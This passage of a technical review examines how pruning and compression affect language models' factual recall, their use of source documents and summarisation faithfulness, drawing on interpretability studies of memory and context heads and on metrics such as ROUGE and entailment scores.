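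Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to three of the 32 feed-forward layers in OLMo-2 7B and left the attention heads unchanged. Given the first 64 tokens of a memorised passage, the original model reproduced the next 48 exactly in 99.9% of cases, compared with 3.4% for the edited model. The edit raised perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84. The table shows some of the effects on other tasks.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share kept |
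|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (closed-book) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| TriviaQA (closed-book) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| TriviaQA with the relevant Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Boolean expressions (logic) | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

Across the main tests, the edited model kept 74–86% of its closed-book accuracy and 93–99% of its open-book accuracy. It kept 66–74% of its accuracy in mathematics and 95–106% in logic.

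The two TriviaQA rows are the most informative. The original model did slightly worse with the Wikipedia page than without it. The edited model scored 7.2 percentage points higher with the page, so it must have found some answers there that it could no longer recall. This is good evidence that a model can lose facts without losing its ability to find them in a source.

Ordinary pruning may not separate recalling facts from reading a source so cleanly, because it removes attention weights too. Merullo and colleagues also didn't test questions where the source contradicts what the model memorized, so their results can't show which answer the edited model would give in a conflict.

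The losses in arithmetic show that low-curvature weights do more than store facts. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that models either memorise such sums or use narrow mechanisms for exact calculation. They don't claim to have deleted memories permanently, because further training would probably restore some.

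### Which facts go first

Merullo and colleagues had sorted the kinds of fact roughly by how common they are in training data, and the edit reduced accuracy most on the rarest. Accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, studied this pattern on a larger scale in November 2026. They damaged eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise to the weights, and the others were Wanda, SparseGPT and a quantisation method called GPTQ. They gave the models 16 tasks, each in four answer formats, and measured how much of its original score a model kept:

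c = (a − κ) / (a₀ − κ) ≈ exp(−n·h)

Here a₀ and a are the accuracies before and after the damage, κ is the accuracy of guessing, h is the strength of the damage, and n is the task's fragility. Tasks failed in a similar order whatever the damage. Within a model, the order under compression had a median correlation of 0.875 with the order under random damage.

Subtracting κ matters because correct guesses can make a task look robust. If guessing gives 50% and a model scores 70%, a relative drop of 5% takes the score to 66.5%, which removes 17.5% of the model's advantage over guessing. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of fragile and robust tasks, allowing for guesses and differences in answer format. In nine, the reported difference shrank, vanished or reversed.

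This problem affects Jin and colleagues' tests of learning a rule from examples, where tolerable sparsities were 60–70%, because a model could often guess the right label. It affects their comparison of closed-book and open-book questions much less, because both required an exact written answer, which a model would rarely guess.

Wang and Bagci conclude that fact recall isn't a single ability. Questions about the capitals of well-known countries were among the most robust tasks in every model, while a set of general-knowledge questions was more fragile than average. One reason is the answer margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and its strongest rival. An answer survives as long as the damage changes this gap by less than its size. In their data, fragility was roughly proportional to 1/margin². If damage leaves one task with 40% of its score, a task with twice the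 margin, and so a quarter of the fragility, keeps about 80%.

This suggests another explanation for Jin and colleagues' results. A passage that contains the answer probably widens the margin, so open-book answers could survive more pruning even if recalling facts and reading a passage relied on similar numbers of weights.

Among facts that the original models knew, those with rare answers disappeared first. Wang and Bagci counted how often each country and its capital appeared together in a large collection of training text. The rank correlation between these counts and the survival of the facts had a median of 0.42. For science questions, the correlation between the answer's frequency and survival was 0.38. When the models only had to look up a code in the prompt, the correlation with the code's frequency was just 0.08. All seven kinds of damage affected rare answers more.

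*ACE-Compression* (2026) similarly reports that compression harmed knowledge about particular roles more than broad academic knowledge. The gap was modest with quantisation and wider with pruning.

Pruning therefore still erases rare facts first, but common facts can outlast many other abilities. This may be why UniComp, a 2026 comparison of compression methods, found that knowledge survived while reasoning and instruction-following got worse.

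This complicates the Boston example. "Bolton" is the rarer name, so pruning is more likely to destroy a correct memory of Khan's birthplace than a general tendency to write "Boston". When damaged models gave the wrong capital, the city they named was usually more common in the training text than the right one. Such answers made up only 2–11% of all wrong answers, and the models had no source. Even so, a model that loses a fact may give a familiar but false answer instead. Whether it would then use the article to correct that error depends on how well it can still read.

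Wang and Bagci's results apply only to short answers. They also tried four tasks with longer outputs, such as solving problems step by step and writing code, but none was summarisation. Only 10 of 16 task-model combinations kept roughly the same place in the order when the type of damage changed.

### Can larger models still read?

Jin and colleagues averaged over models of different sizes, which could hide a difference between small and large ones. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found such a difference in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* when they damaged the attention heads that retrieve names from a prompt. Their test sentences resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They measured the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John", which are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities.

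Gupta and colleagues disabled enough retrieval heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. They then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data. The table shows the smallest and largest models.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Support removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Amount the rest of the model restored | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Loss in the final output | about −0.05 | about 0.38 |

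The smallest model made up for the whole loss, while the largest made up for about a quarter of it. Part of the reason is that some heads normally reduce the score of a name that earlier heads have retrieved. When retrieval weakens, these heads reduce the score less, which offsets some of the damage. They normally subtract about 1.1 logits from the gap in the smallest model but only about 0.2 in the largest, so they can offset little there. Other heads also compensated less in the larger models.

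Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they quantised the retrieval heads to 4 bits. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest. When they removed half of the attention heads, larger models recovered less if the removed heads included an unusually large number of the most important retrieval heads. With more typical selections, there was no steady trend with model size.

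These results show that reading can be more vulnerable in a larger model, but they don't show that ordinary pruning destroys it. The undamaged 12-billion-parameter model favoured the right name by 4.32 logits, so a loss of 0.38 would seldom change its answer. Gupta and colleagues also chose which heads to damage and spared those that suppress names, whereas Wanda and SparseGPT don't target or spare particular heads.

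Model size matters for the original hypothesis because Chrysostomou and colleagues pruned a model with 70 billion parameters. The largest model Jin and colleagues tested has 33 billion, and the largest Pythia model has 12 billion, so neither experiment shows how well a 70-billion-parameter model can still read a source after pruning.

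## How do memory and source compete inside a model?

If pruning removes facts from a model but leaves it able to read, the way the model combines what it remembers with what it reads determines whether it then relies more on its source. Attention heads and feed-forward layers make adjustments that add up, and the total determines the score (the logit) of every word the model could write next. Memory and source compete in that sum, where a component can favour the source's word by raising its score or by lowering a competing word's score.

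### What feed-forward layers add

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined what the keys and values in these layers represent. They write the layer's weighted sum of values more compactly, as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where the rows of K are the keys and the rows of V are the values.

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence openings that activated it most, and experts found at least one repeated pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the pattern was often just a shared last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, it was more often a shared topic, such as television shows. The researchers also converted each value vector into word probabilities. In the upper layers, the most probable word for a value matched the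 word that followed its key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

Few of these patterns look like a single fact such as Amir Khan's birthplace. A typical input also activated hundreds of a layer's 4,096 memories at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any memory. Pruning such a layer therefore changes a mixture of memories, which may change the layer's top word, and is unlikely to delete facts one at a time.

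Feed-forward layers do not hold all the facts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head that can produce some capital cities from only the vector for a country's name. Augenstein reports that her group could remove most of the feed-forward neurons it tested without changing a model's predictions much. However, Jin, Clement and colleagues had earlier found that pruning feed-forward layers harms recall more than pruning attention layers.

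### Heads that favour memory or the source

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. They calculated how much each attention head raised the score of "Warsaw" relative to "London". In Pythia-1.4B, one of the 384 heads stood out as a memory head, meaning that it favored the remembered answer. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, the model gave the prompt's answer 86% of the time, up from 26%, and the remembered answer 4% of the time, down from 43%.

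A negative multiplier reverses the head's effect, so this is a stronger intervention than deleting it. The head mainly promoted geographical words, and the same adjustment failed on a broader set of facts, where both remembered answers and answers from the prompt became rarer.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced the order of events in GPT-2 XL by switching off parts of the model. Early feed-forward layers add information to the vectors for words such as "France". Attention then moves information about the question to the final position, where the model produces its answer. In later layers, memory heads extract "Paris" from the vector for "France", while context heads copy the competing answer, "Rome", from the false statement.

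The group then deleted whole heads, a form of structured pruning. Across eight models, deleting context heads raised the share of remembered capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. Deleting memory heads instead raised the share of capitals taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. When the false capital appeared in a longer document, Llama-2 7B, one of the models in the summarisation study, gave it only 4.0% of the time. Deleting memory heads raised that to 73.4%.

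Pruning can therefore make a model rely much more on its memory or much more on its source, depending on which heads it removes. Wanda and SparseGPT don't distinguish between the two kinds of head, so these results show only what pruning could do to a summariser.

A memory head can favor the memorized answer without retrieving it, by suppressing the competing answer in the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model continued with the false answer in 96% of cases. Two heads provided almost 70% of the opposition to that answer, and they did so by attending to "Google" and lowering its score rather than raising the score of "Apple". Multiplying their attention to the false word by five increased the share of true answers from 4% to 50%.

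*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur et al., 2025) repeated the study and found the same pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. However, many of the prompts contained the true answer in the product's name, as in "Honda Aviator", and boosting the two heads was much less effective on other topics. In Llama 3.1 8B, similar interventions raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either newer models spread this work over more heads, or the method fails to find the important ones.

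### Longer answers

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied full responses from the RAGTruth collection in the chat version of Llama-2 7B, which are closer to summaries than one-word answers are. For each attention head, the study measured the similarity between the source words the head attended to and the word being generated. For each feed-forward layer, it measured how much the layer changed the next-word probabilities.

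In responses with hallucinations, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had lower source scores on average, and the later feed-forward layers changed the probabilities more. Disturbing the copying heads and these later layers affected the model's predictions of faithful responses more than disturbing other components did. Sun, Zang and colleagues conclude that hallucinations occur mainly because later layers add too much parametric knowledge and the model loses information its heads have already copied. Heads that overlook the source altogether are a less common problem.

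The feed-forward measure counts every change in the probabilities as parametric knowledge, even changes that concern grammar or style, so it may overstate the role of stored facts. The result also fits poorly with Jin, Cao and colleagues' finding that switching off late feed-forward layers had little effect on one-word answers. If both causes are real, pruning could reduce hallucination by weakening feed-forward layers but increase it if more copied information is lost. ParamMute tests the first effect by deliberately suppressing some feed-forward layers.

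### Heads that change sides

The division into memory heads and context heads is less stable than the early studies suggested. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared two kinds of conflict in Gemma-2B, a single false sentence about a capital and a coherent passage supporting the false claim. They removed heads one at a time and recorded the change in the probability of the source's answer. The table shows the four heads with the largest effects for the single-sentence conflict.

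| Head removed (layer, head) | Change with one false sentence | Change with a coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads opposed the source when it was a sentence and supported it when it was a persuasive paragraph. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) cite this in *Memory vs. Context?* as evidence that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. This change is more than slight, but it is smaller than the change from either format to a real news article.

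The effects of removing several heads also aren't the sum of their individual effects. Li and colleagues tested heads that each made the remembered answer more likely in the passage test when removed alone. Removing the top head raised that answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it to only 0.14. Pruning at 50% sparsity changes every layer at once, so knowing every head's usual role wouldn't be enough to predict the result.

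In a simplified two-layer transformer, Li and colleagues show how one head can serve both purposes. The model gives the remembered answer if

exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

and the source's answer otherwise. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the source's answer and to the subject of the question. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then writes the copied answer and the remembered one. All four belong to the same head, so removing it destroys both abilities.

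### General damage can look like reliance on the source

A simpler calculation shows what damage can do to the final choice. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a model can give only two answers, a remembered one with a score of 3 and the source's with a score of 2. The probability of the source's answer is

P(source) = e² / (e² + e³) = 0.27

If pruning halves only the memory score, the probability of the source's answer rises to 0.62. If it halves both scores, the probability still rises, to 0.38, even though pruning has not selectively erased facts. It rises because the gap between the scores narrows, which moves the choice closer to even. A shift towards the source is therefore not enough to show that pruning damages memory more than it damages reading.

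However, halving both scores raises the probability of whichever answer was behind, and it can't raise the source's probability above 0.5. If the source had started ahead by 3 to 2, the same damage would have lowered its probability from 0.73 to 0.62.

Li and colleagues found something similar when they switched off whole layers, or just the attention or feed-forward part of a layer. Nearly every removal made the true capital less likely when the prompt contained no false statement, and more likely when it contained a coherent false passage, which Gemma-2B almost always followed. With the false passage, the true capital's probability started at about 0.03, so it had little room to fall. The results were mixed when the prompt contained a single false sentence.

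For most words in a summary, the model probably already ranks the source's word above the one from memory. General damage to the model would then narrow that gap, but it would also correct some of the words where memory's choice had ranked first. Overall, hallucination could rise or fall.

Real models can also write a word that neither memory nor the source suggests. The next table adds ten such words to the example, each with a score of 0. In its last row, memory is unchanged and the source is stronger.

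| Invented case | Memory score | Source score | Source, if only two answers exist | Source, with ten other words | Memory, with ten other words | The ten other words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 3 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Memory halved | 1.5 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Both halved | 1.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Source strengthened | 3 | 3.5 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

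If the damage halves both scores, the probability of the source's answer falls from 0.20 to 0.16. The memorisation ratio still improves, from 0.73 to 0.62, because the probability of the remembered answer falls even more.

### Less memory or better use of the source?

"Relies more on the source" can mean that memory contributes less or that the model makes stronger use of the source, and only the second is an improvement in reading. The memorisation ratio can't distinguish between them. Halving memory and strengthening the source both give a ratio of 0.38, but the source's answer has a probability of 0.34 in the first case and 0.52 in the second.

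If Chrysostomou and colleagues are right that pruned models depend more on the document, the most likely reason is that pruning weakened the models' memory. Pruning without retraining doesn't reward the model for copying more accurately, and even SparseGPT's adjustments are only meant to preserve each layer's original output.

Deletion alone can increase the source's influence by removing attention heads that suppress copying. Ortu and colleagues found two such heads in GPT-2 small, which lower the score of a copied word. When they removed both, true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%, even though the heads had hardly promoted those answers. A pruned summariser might likewise keep its facts but copy more because it has lost some of the heads that restrain copying.

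Yu and colleagues' interventions suggest that weakening memory is the easier way to get answers from the prompt. Boosting the head that most favoured the prompt increased such answers by only about 12 percentage points, compared with 60 for reversing the memory head. But the two-score picture doesn't explain all their results. The share of answers that matched neither the prompt nor memory fell from about 31% to 10% when they reversed the memory head, and rose when they boosted the other one, the opposite of what the invented example predicts in both cases. A single head evidently affects many words at once, so counting the other answers isn't enough to tell which kind of change has taken place.

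### Well-known facts resist more

If weaker memory leads to more use of the source, models should follow the source more often on facts they recall less reliably. Yu and colleagues found this pattern with capital cities. The more often a country appeared in Pythia's training data, the more often the model gave its real capital even when the source stated a false one. Models also gave the false capital less often when that city was common in the data.

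Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the test in September 2026 on 31 models, with 47,299 prompts. The frequency effect held in 17 of them but disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Those two models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so they may have learned even obscure capitals firmly. Or the frequency measure, which came from a general collection of web and news text, may not have matched Qwen's training data.

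The prompt's wording mattered more than frequency. Qwen3-14B never preferred the remembered capital when asked the standard question, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. How much a model relies on memory evidently depends on the prompt, so a single prompt can't measure it.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five newer models in May 2026 with 450 questions, mostly about creative works. Each model saw a sentence containing a false answer, either before it had answered the question or after it had answered from memory. The table compares the least and most popular thirds of the subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views.

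| Model | Followed the sentence alone: obscure / popular | Followed it after answering first: obscure / popular |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 98.7% | 95.3% / 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% / 98.7% | 94.6% / 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% / 97.3% | 96.0% / 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% / 94.0% | 64.4% / 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% / 72.0% | 84.6% / 53.8% |

When a model had already given an answer, each one-unit increase in log-popularity lowered its odds of following the sentence by 31–40%. One unit means about 2.7 times as many page views if the logarithms are natural, as the figures suggest. For example, cutting the odds by a third, from 9:1 to 6:1, lowers the rate of following the sentence from 90% to about 86%. The effect was weakest for Gemini, where it depended on how Jeripity Venkata counted evasive answers.

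The first column of results is closer to summarisation, because a summariser hasn't answered anything before it reads the document. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, all five followed it almost every time. So memory may rarely lead current models to contradict a source they have been told to use. These tests don't cover unsupported additions, such as Khan's Olympic medal, where the source contains no competing answer.

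Popularity is also only a stand-in for what a model knows. Whether the model originally answered a question correctly is a more direct measure. In a version of the test where the prompt included each model's earlier answer, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

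Augenstein reports that in her group's tests, models resisted the source more on facts that change often, and how often a fact changes predicted resistance better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, but those counts include edits unrelated to the fact in question. Most of the 450 questions were also about things that don't change, such as who directed a film.

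The evidence on popularity supports the third step in the argument, that a model with weaker memory relies more on its source, but it also suggests a limit to how much pruning can increase that reliance. Wang and Bagci found that compression erases rare facts first. If models already follow the source on rare facts, pruning mostly removes memories that seldom overrode it. The well-known facts that most often override the source are also the most likely to survive pruning.

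### Mixed evidence on model size

Larger models store more facts, so they might follow their sources less. Longpre and colleagues found that the memorisation ratio rose with model size in their question-answering tests. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same tendency across 31 models, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of remembered answers. There were exceptions within families, such as Pythia, where larger models gave fewer remembered answers to questions about company headquarters.

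Wei and colleagues (2023) found the reverse in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. They gave models examples with flipped labels, such as a favourable review marked negative. Large models applied the flipped labels to new cases, while small models kept the usual meanings. Augenstein likewise reports that larger models are better on average at using the text they receive.

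These results are compatible if both memory and reading improve with model size. Flipped labels test whether a model can learn an unusual rule from several consistent examples, which small models may be unable to do. Copying "London" from the previous sentence is easy for almost any model, so on that task small and large models differ mainly in how strongly they have memorized "Warsaw".

Fouilhé and colleagues' closed-book scores support this explanation. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could name none of the book authors in the test, so they had no stored answer to compete with the source. For book authors and company founders, the correlation between model size and remembered answers was 0.81. It was only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which models above about a billion parameters could mostly name without a source. Much of small models' apparent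 reliance on the source may therefore come from lacking a stored answer, which is the condition pruning is supposed to create in a large model.

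## Is the cause lost knowledge, or simply more copying?

If losing facts makes a model rely more on its source, the effect should grow as pruning removes more weights. Chrysostomou and colleagues tested this by applying unstructured pruning to their five models with SparseGPT and Wanda, at sparsities from 10% to 50%. At each level they recalculated the hallucination risk ratios, where a value below 1 means the pruned model has a lower hallucination risk. They also compared the summaries with the source documents, using ROUGE for wording and BERTScore for meaning. They reasoned that if overlap in wording rose with sparsity, pruned models might be relying more on the source.

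### Overlap and risk at different sparsities

Risk fell as sparsity rose. Llama-2 13B pruned with Wanda had a SummaC-ZS ratio of 0.98 at 10% sparsity, 0.90 at 30% and 0.73 at 50%. OPT-IML 30B pruned with SparseGPT had ratios of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90 at the same levels.

Overlap changed less regularly. In Mistral 7B and OPT-IML 30B, it was higher than in the original model from 20% sparsity onwards. In the Llama-2 models, it fell until 30%, then rose above the original level by 50%. Similarity in meaning barely changed in almost all models.

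Chrysostomou and colleagues then calculated Pearson correlations between overlap and risk, where −1 means that the points lie on a falling straight line. For ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest shared sequence, 17 of the 20 correlations were stronger than −0.8, and Mistral's were −0.96 or −0.97. For ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, the correlations ranged from −0.39 to −0.93.

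The group also compared the two pruning patterns at 50% sparsity. The 2:4 pattern, which lowers the risk scores more, gave higher overlap than unstructured pruning in 114 of 150 comparisons. Those comparisons cover only 50 pairs of summary sets, each compared on three ROUGE scores.

The correlations could be this strong even if overlap had no effect on hallucination, because overlap and hallucination both change with sparsity, as does anything else that pruning damages. Across the three values for Llama-2 13B, the risk ratio's correlation with sparsity itself is −0.98.

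They also rest on about five sparsity levels, so a single level can largely determine them. In the next table, the risk ratios at 10%, 30% and 50% are real values for Llama-2 13B. The other numbers are invented to follow the pattern in the Llama-2 models.

| Sparsity | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Overlap, relative to the original model | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

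In the real Llama-2 models, risk scores fell before overlap began to rise, so something other than greater overlap lowered them at first. Overlap and risk both fall across the first three levels, with a correlation of +0.99. Across all five levels the correlation is −0.83, which taken alone looks like good evidence that more overlap means less risk.

ROUGE is also an imperfect measure of copying because it usually depends on the summary's length. The common F1 version of ROUGE-1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts. For a 600-word article, a 60-word summary made entirely of the article's words scores 120/660, or 0.18. A 100-word summary that takes 80 words from the article scores 160/700, or 0.23, even though a smaller share of the summary is copied. The dip in Llama-2's overlap could therefore reflect more paraphrasing or just shorter summaries.

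A more serious gap is that the study has no closed-book tests, so it doesn't measure lost knowledge, the supposed cause. Its data only connect sparsity with overlap and overlap with risk.

### How copying could produce the same result

The rival explanation is that pruning makes a model worse at rephrasing, so it copies more from the source and scores better on faithfulness even if it has kept every fact.

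Suppose the article about Amir Khan includes the sentence "Khan took his family to a safari park in northern California." Here are two possible summaries, with invented scores from an entailment model.

| Summary | Supported by the article? | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and his relatives went to see wild animals on the American West Coast. | Yes | 0.70 |
| Khan took his family to a safari park in northern California. | Yes | 0.99 |

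If the original model wrote the first summary and the pruned model wrote the second, the SummaC-ZS ratio would be 0.70/0.99, or 0.71. That is close to the average of 0.67 for Llama-2 7B with SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern. But neither summary contains a hallucination, and the pruned model might still answer "Boston" if someone asked for Khan's birthplace without giving it the article.

Some of the pruned models' mistakes look like copying. Chrysostomou and colleagues noticed that summaries repeated themselves when the source did. One article gave the same price estimate for a set of letters twice, and so did the summary. Another summary shared eleven consecutive words with its source, ending in "the 2018 tournament". Readers marked this as an omission because the summary should have named the World Cup. These are only two examples, but a model that rephrased freely would have been less likely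 to make either mistake.

Similarity in meaning stayed level while overlap in wording rose, which also fits the copying explanation. Chrysostomou and colleagues take this as a sign that pruned models focus more on the document, but we would equally expect it if the models conveyed the same content with less rephrasing.

### How much difference copying makes

To support the link between overlap and faithfulness, the pruning study cites *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020), in which people judged summary sentences from models trained on two news datasets. For CNN and Daily Mail, 64–95% of the judgements were "faithful", depending on the model, and 13–50% of three-word sequences were new. For XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, 39–61% of the judgements were "faithful" and 97–99% of the sequences were new.

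That comparison changes the training data along with the amount of copying. Within the CNN and Daily Mail group, the model that copied most scored 70% for faithfulness, while a stronger model with three times as many new sequences scored 95%. Copying fragments can also introduce errors. Durmus and colleagues quote a summary that gives March 5, 1898, as the date the world's oldest person died, but the article gives it as her date of birth.

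Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, isolated the effect of copying better, by changing how much a model copied without changing its weights. Whenever BART, an older summarization model, copied a run of n words, they multiplied the summary's probability by

λ = 2^(−n²/h²)

With h set to 4, copying four words halves the probability, and copying eight divides it by 16. Using 1/λ instead rewards copying. The table shows results for the model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles. People judged one sentence from each of 600 summaries per setting. The abstractiveness score runs from 0 for pure copying to 100 for no copying.

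| Setting | Abstractiveness | Sentences consistent with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying | 9.7 | 94.8% |
| No adjustment | 17.6 | 91.2% |
| Mild penalty for copying | 43.5 | 87.0% |
| Strong penalty for copying | 70.8 | 76.7% |

The model's stored knowledge was identical in all four rows, so lost facts can't explain any of the differences. The first two rows are closest to what pruning might do. A modest increase in copying cut the share of inconsistent sentences by about two-fifths, from 8.8% to 5.2%. A recent chat model may make fewer errors than BART when paraphrasing, in which case copying would help it less.

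Copying doesn't fully explain differences in faithfulness. Dreyer and colleagues estimated that, at an abstractiveness of 50, BART would score 84.4% on faithfulness when trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles and 56.7% when trained on XSum. Pruned and original models could also differ at the same level of copying, but the pruning study didn't make that comparison.

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that come from the source, and density, which reflects how long the copied passages are. Unlike ROUGE F1, coverage doesn't rise just because a summary gets longer. They divided a set of news headlines into four groups by coverage and trained a separate BART model on each. The models copied different amounts, and none was trained specifically for faithfulness.

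| Model | Coverage | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Trained on the most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |

These four points form a control curve. A method improves "effective faithfulness" only if it scores above the curve at its own level of coverage. One existing method raised faithfulness from the ordinary model's 83.3% to 87.2%, with coverage of 79.6%. A straight line between the last two rows gives about 87.8% at that coverage, so a model that simply copied as much would have been at least as faithful. Ladhak and colleagues beat the curve with a system that chose the least copied summary that a classifier labelled faithful. It scored 84.2% at a coverage of 64.6%, where the curve gives about 81.7%.

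### Why automatic scores may exaggerate the effect

Copying prevents some real errors, but it can also raise a score without preventing any, as in the safari example. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) tested two entailment-based metrics on summaries from 16 systems. The metrics had correlations of 0.36 and 0.38 with human judgements of faithfulness, but 0.59 and 0.76 with density, a measure of copying.

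The metrics correctly identified the more faithful of two systems in 79% and 80% of pairs. Density alone did so in 81%. Among systems that were faithful without copying much, the metrics were right in only 38% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Durmus and colleagues trained a metric not to use density, and it was right in 59% of those pairs.

They didn't test SummaC or HaRiM+, the pruning study's metrics, but SummaC also uses an entailment model and may share the problem. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality? (2024)* reports a related weakness in specialised metrics, which do best on summaries that a shallow neural network classifies easily.

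Replacing the metrics might not solve this. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested metrics on short highlights from hotel descriptions and reviews, which differ from most metrics' training data. Simple word overlap did better than most of the trained metrics, and language models used as judges marked too many errors or too few. Word overlap therefore carries information about faithfulness, so it is hard to separate faithfulness from copying with automatic scores alone.

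Human readers in the pruning study found fewer hallucinations in the pruned Llama-2 7B's summaries than in the original model's, which is some evidence that the improvement is real. But their judgments can't show whether lost knowledge or more copying caused it, because copying also reduces real errors.

### Copying may be how lost knowledge acts

Lost knowledge could itself cause a model to copy more. If pruning removes "Boston" from the model's memory, the article's "Bolton" has less competition, so the model is more likely to copy it, which would prevent the hallucination. Chrysostomou and colleagues propose something close to this, so evidence of copying counts against their explanation only if something other than lost knowledge caused the copying.

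Their view is compatible with where overlap began to rise in the Llama-2 models, which was after 30% sparsity. Jin and colleagues found that closed-book accuracy, averaged over four other models, started to drop noticeably beyond 30–40%. But general damage also increases at these levels.

General damage doesn't obviously lead to copying, either. van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that summarizers are much more likely to favour hallucinated content when they are uncertain. They suggest that an uncertain model falls back on text that was common in training. If pruning mainly made models less certain, one might expect more hallucination. The rival explanation holds only if pruning damages the ability to copy less than the ability to rephrase. That is plausible, given how well open-book answers survive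 pruning, but the pruning study didn't test it.

### Measuring reliance directly

Overlap shows that a word appears in both texts, but not whether the model needed the source to produce it. A more direct test is to remove the source and see how the word's probability changes. Flemings, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Context Influence and Hallucination in Summarization*, define the influence of a source D on a word y as

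influence = |log p(y | D, x, earlier words) − log p(y | x, earlier words)|

Here x is the instruction, and the earlier words are those the model has already written. The source's influence on the whole response is the sum of the values for every word. This measure uses probabilities from the model that wrote the response, whereas HaRiM+ uses those from a separate judge.

The next table applies the formula to the word "Bolton", with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

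| Model | Probability with the article | Probability without it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers Khan's birthplace | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Has forgotten it | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.77 |

Both models would probably write "Bolton", so their summaries would have the same overlap. Only the influence score shows that the second model depends on the article. The score rises here because the model's memory has weakened, not because it reads better.

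Flemings and colleagues found a case where greater overlap with the source came with less influence from it. They gave biomedical questions and PubMed abstracts to two similar models with 1.3 billion parameters each. GPT-Neo's training data included PubMed abstracts, while OPT's did not. GPT-Neo took at least half of its tokens directly from the source in 54 of 1,000 responses, compared with 47 for OPT. Yet the source influenced GPT-Neo less on average, at 38.8 compared with 45.7 for OPT. Some of what GPT-Neo appeared to copy may have come partly from memory.

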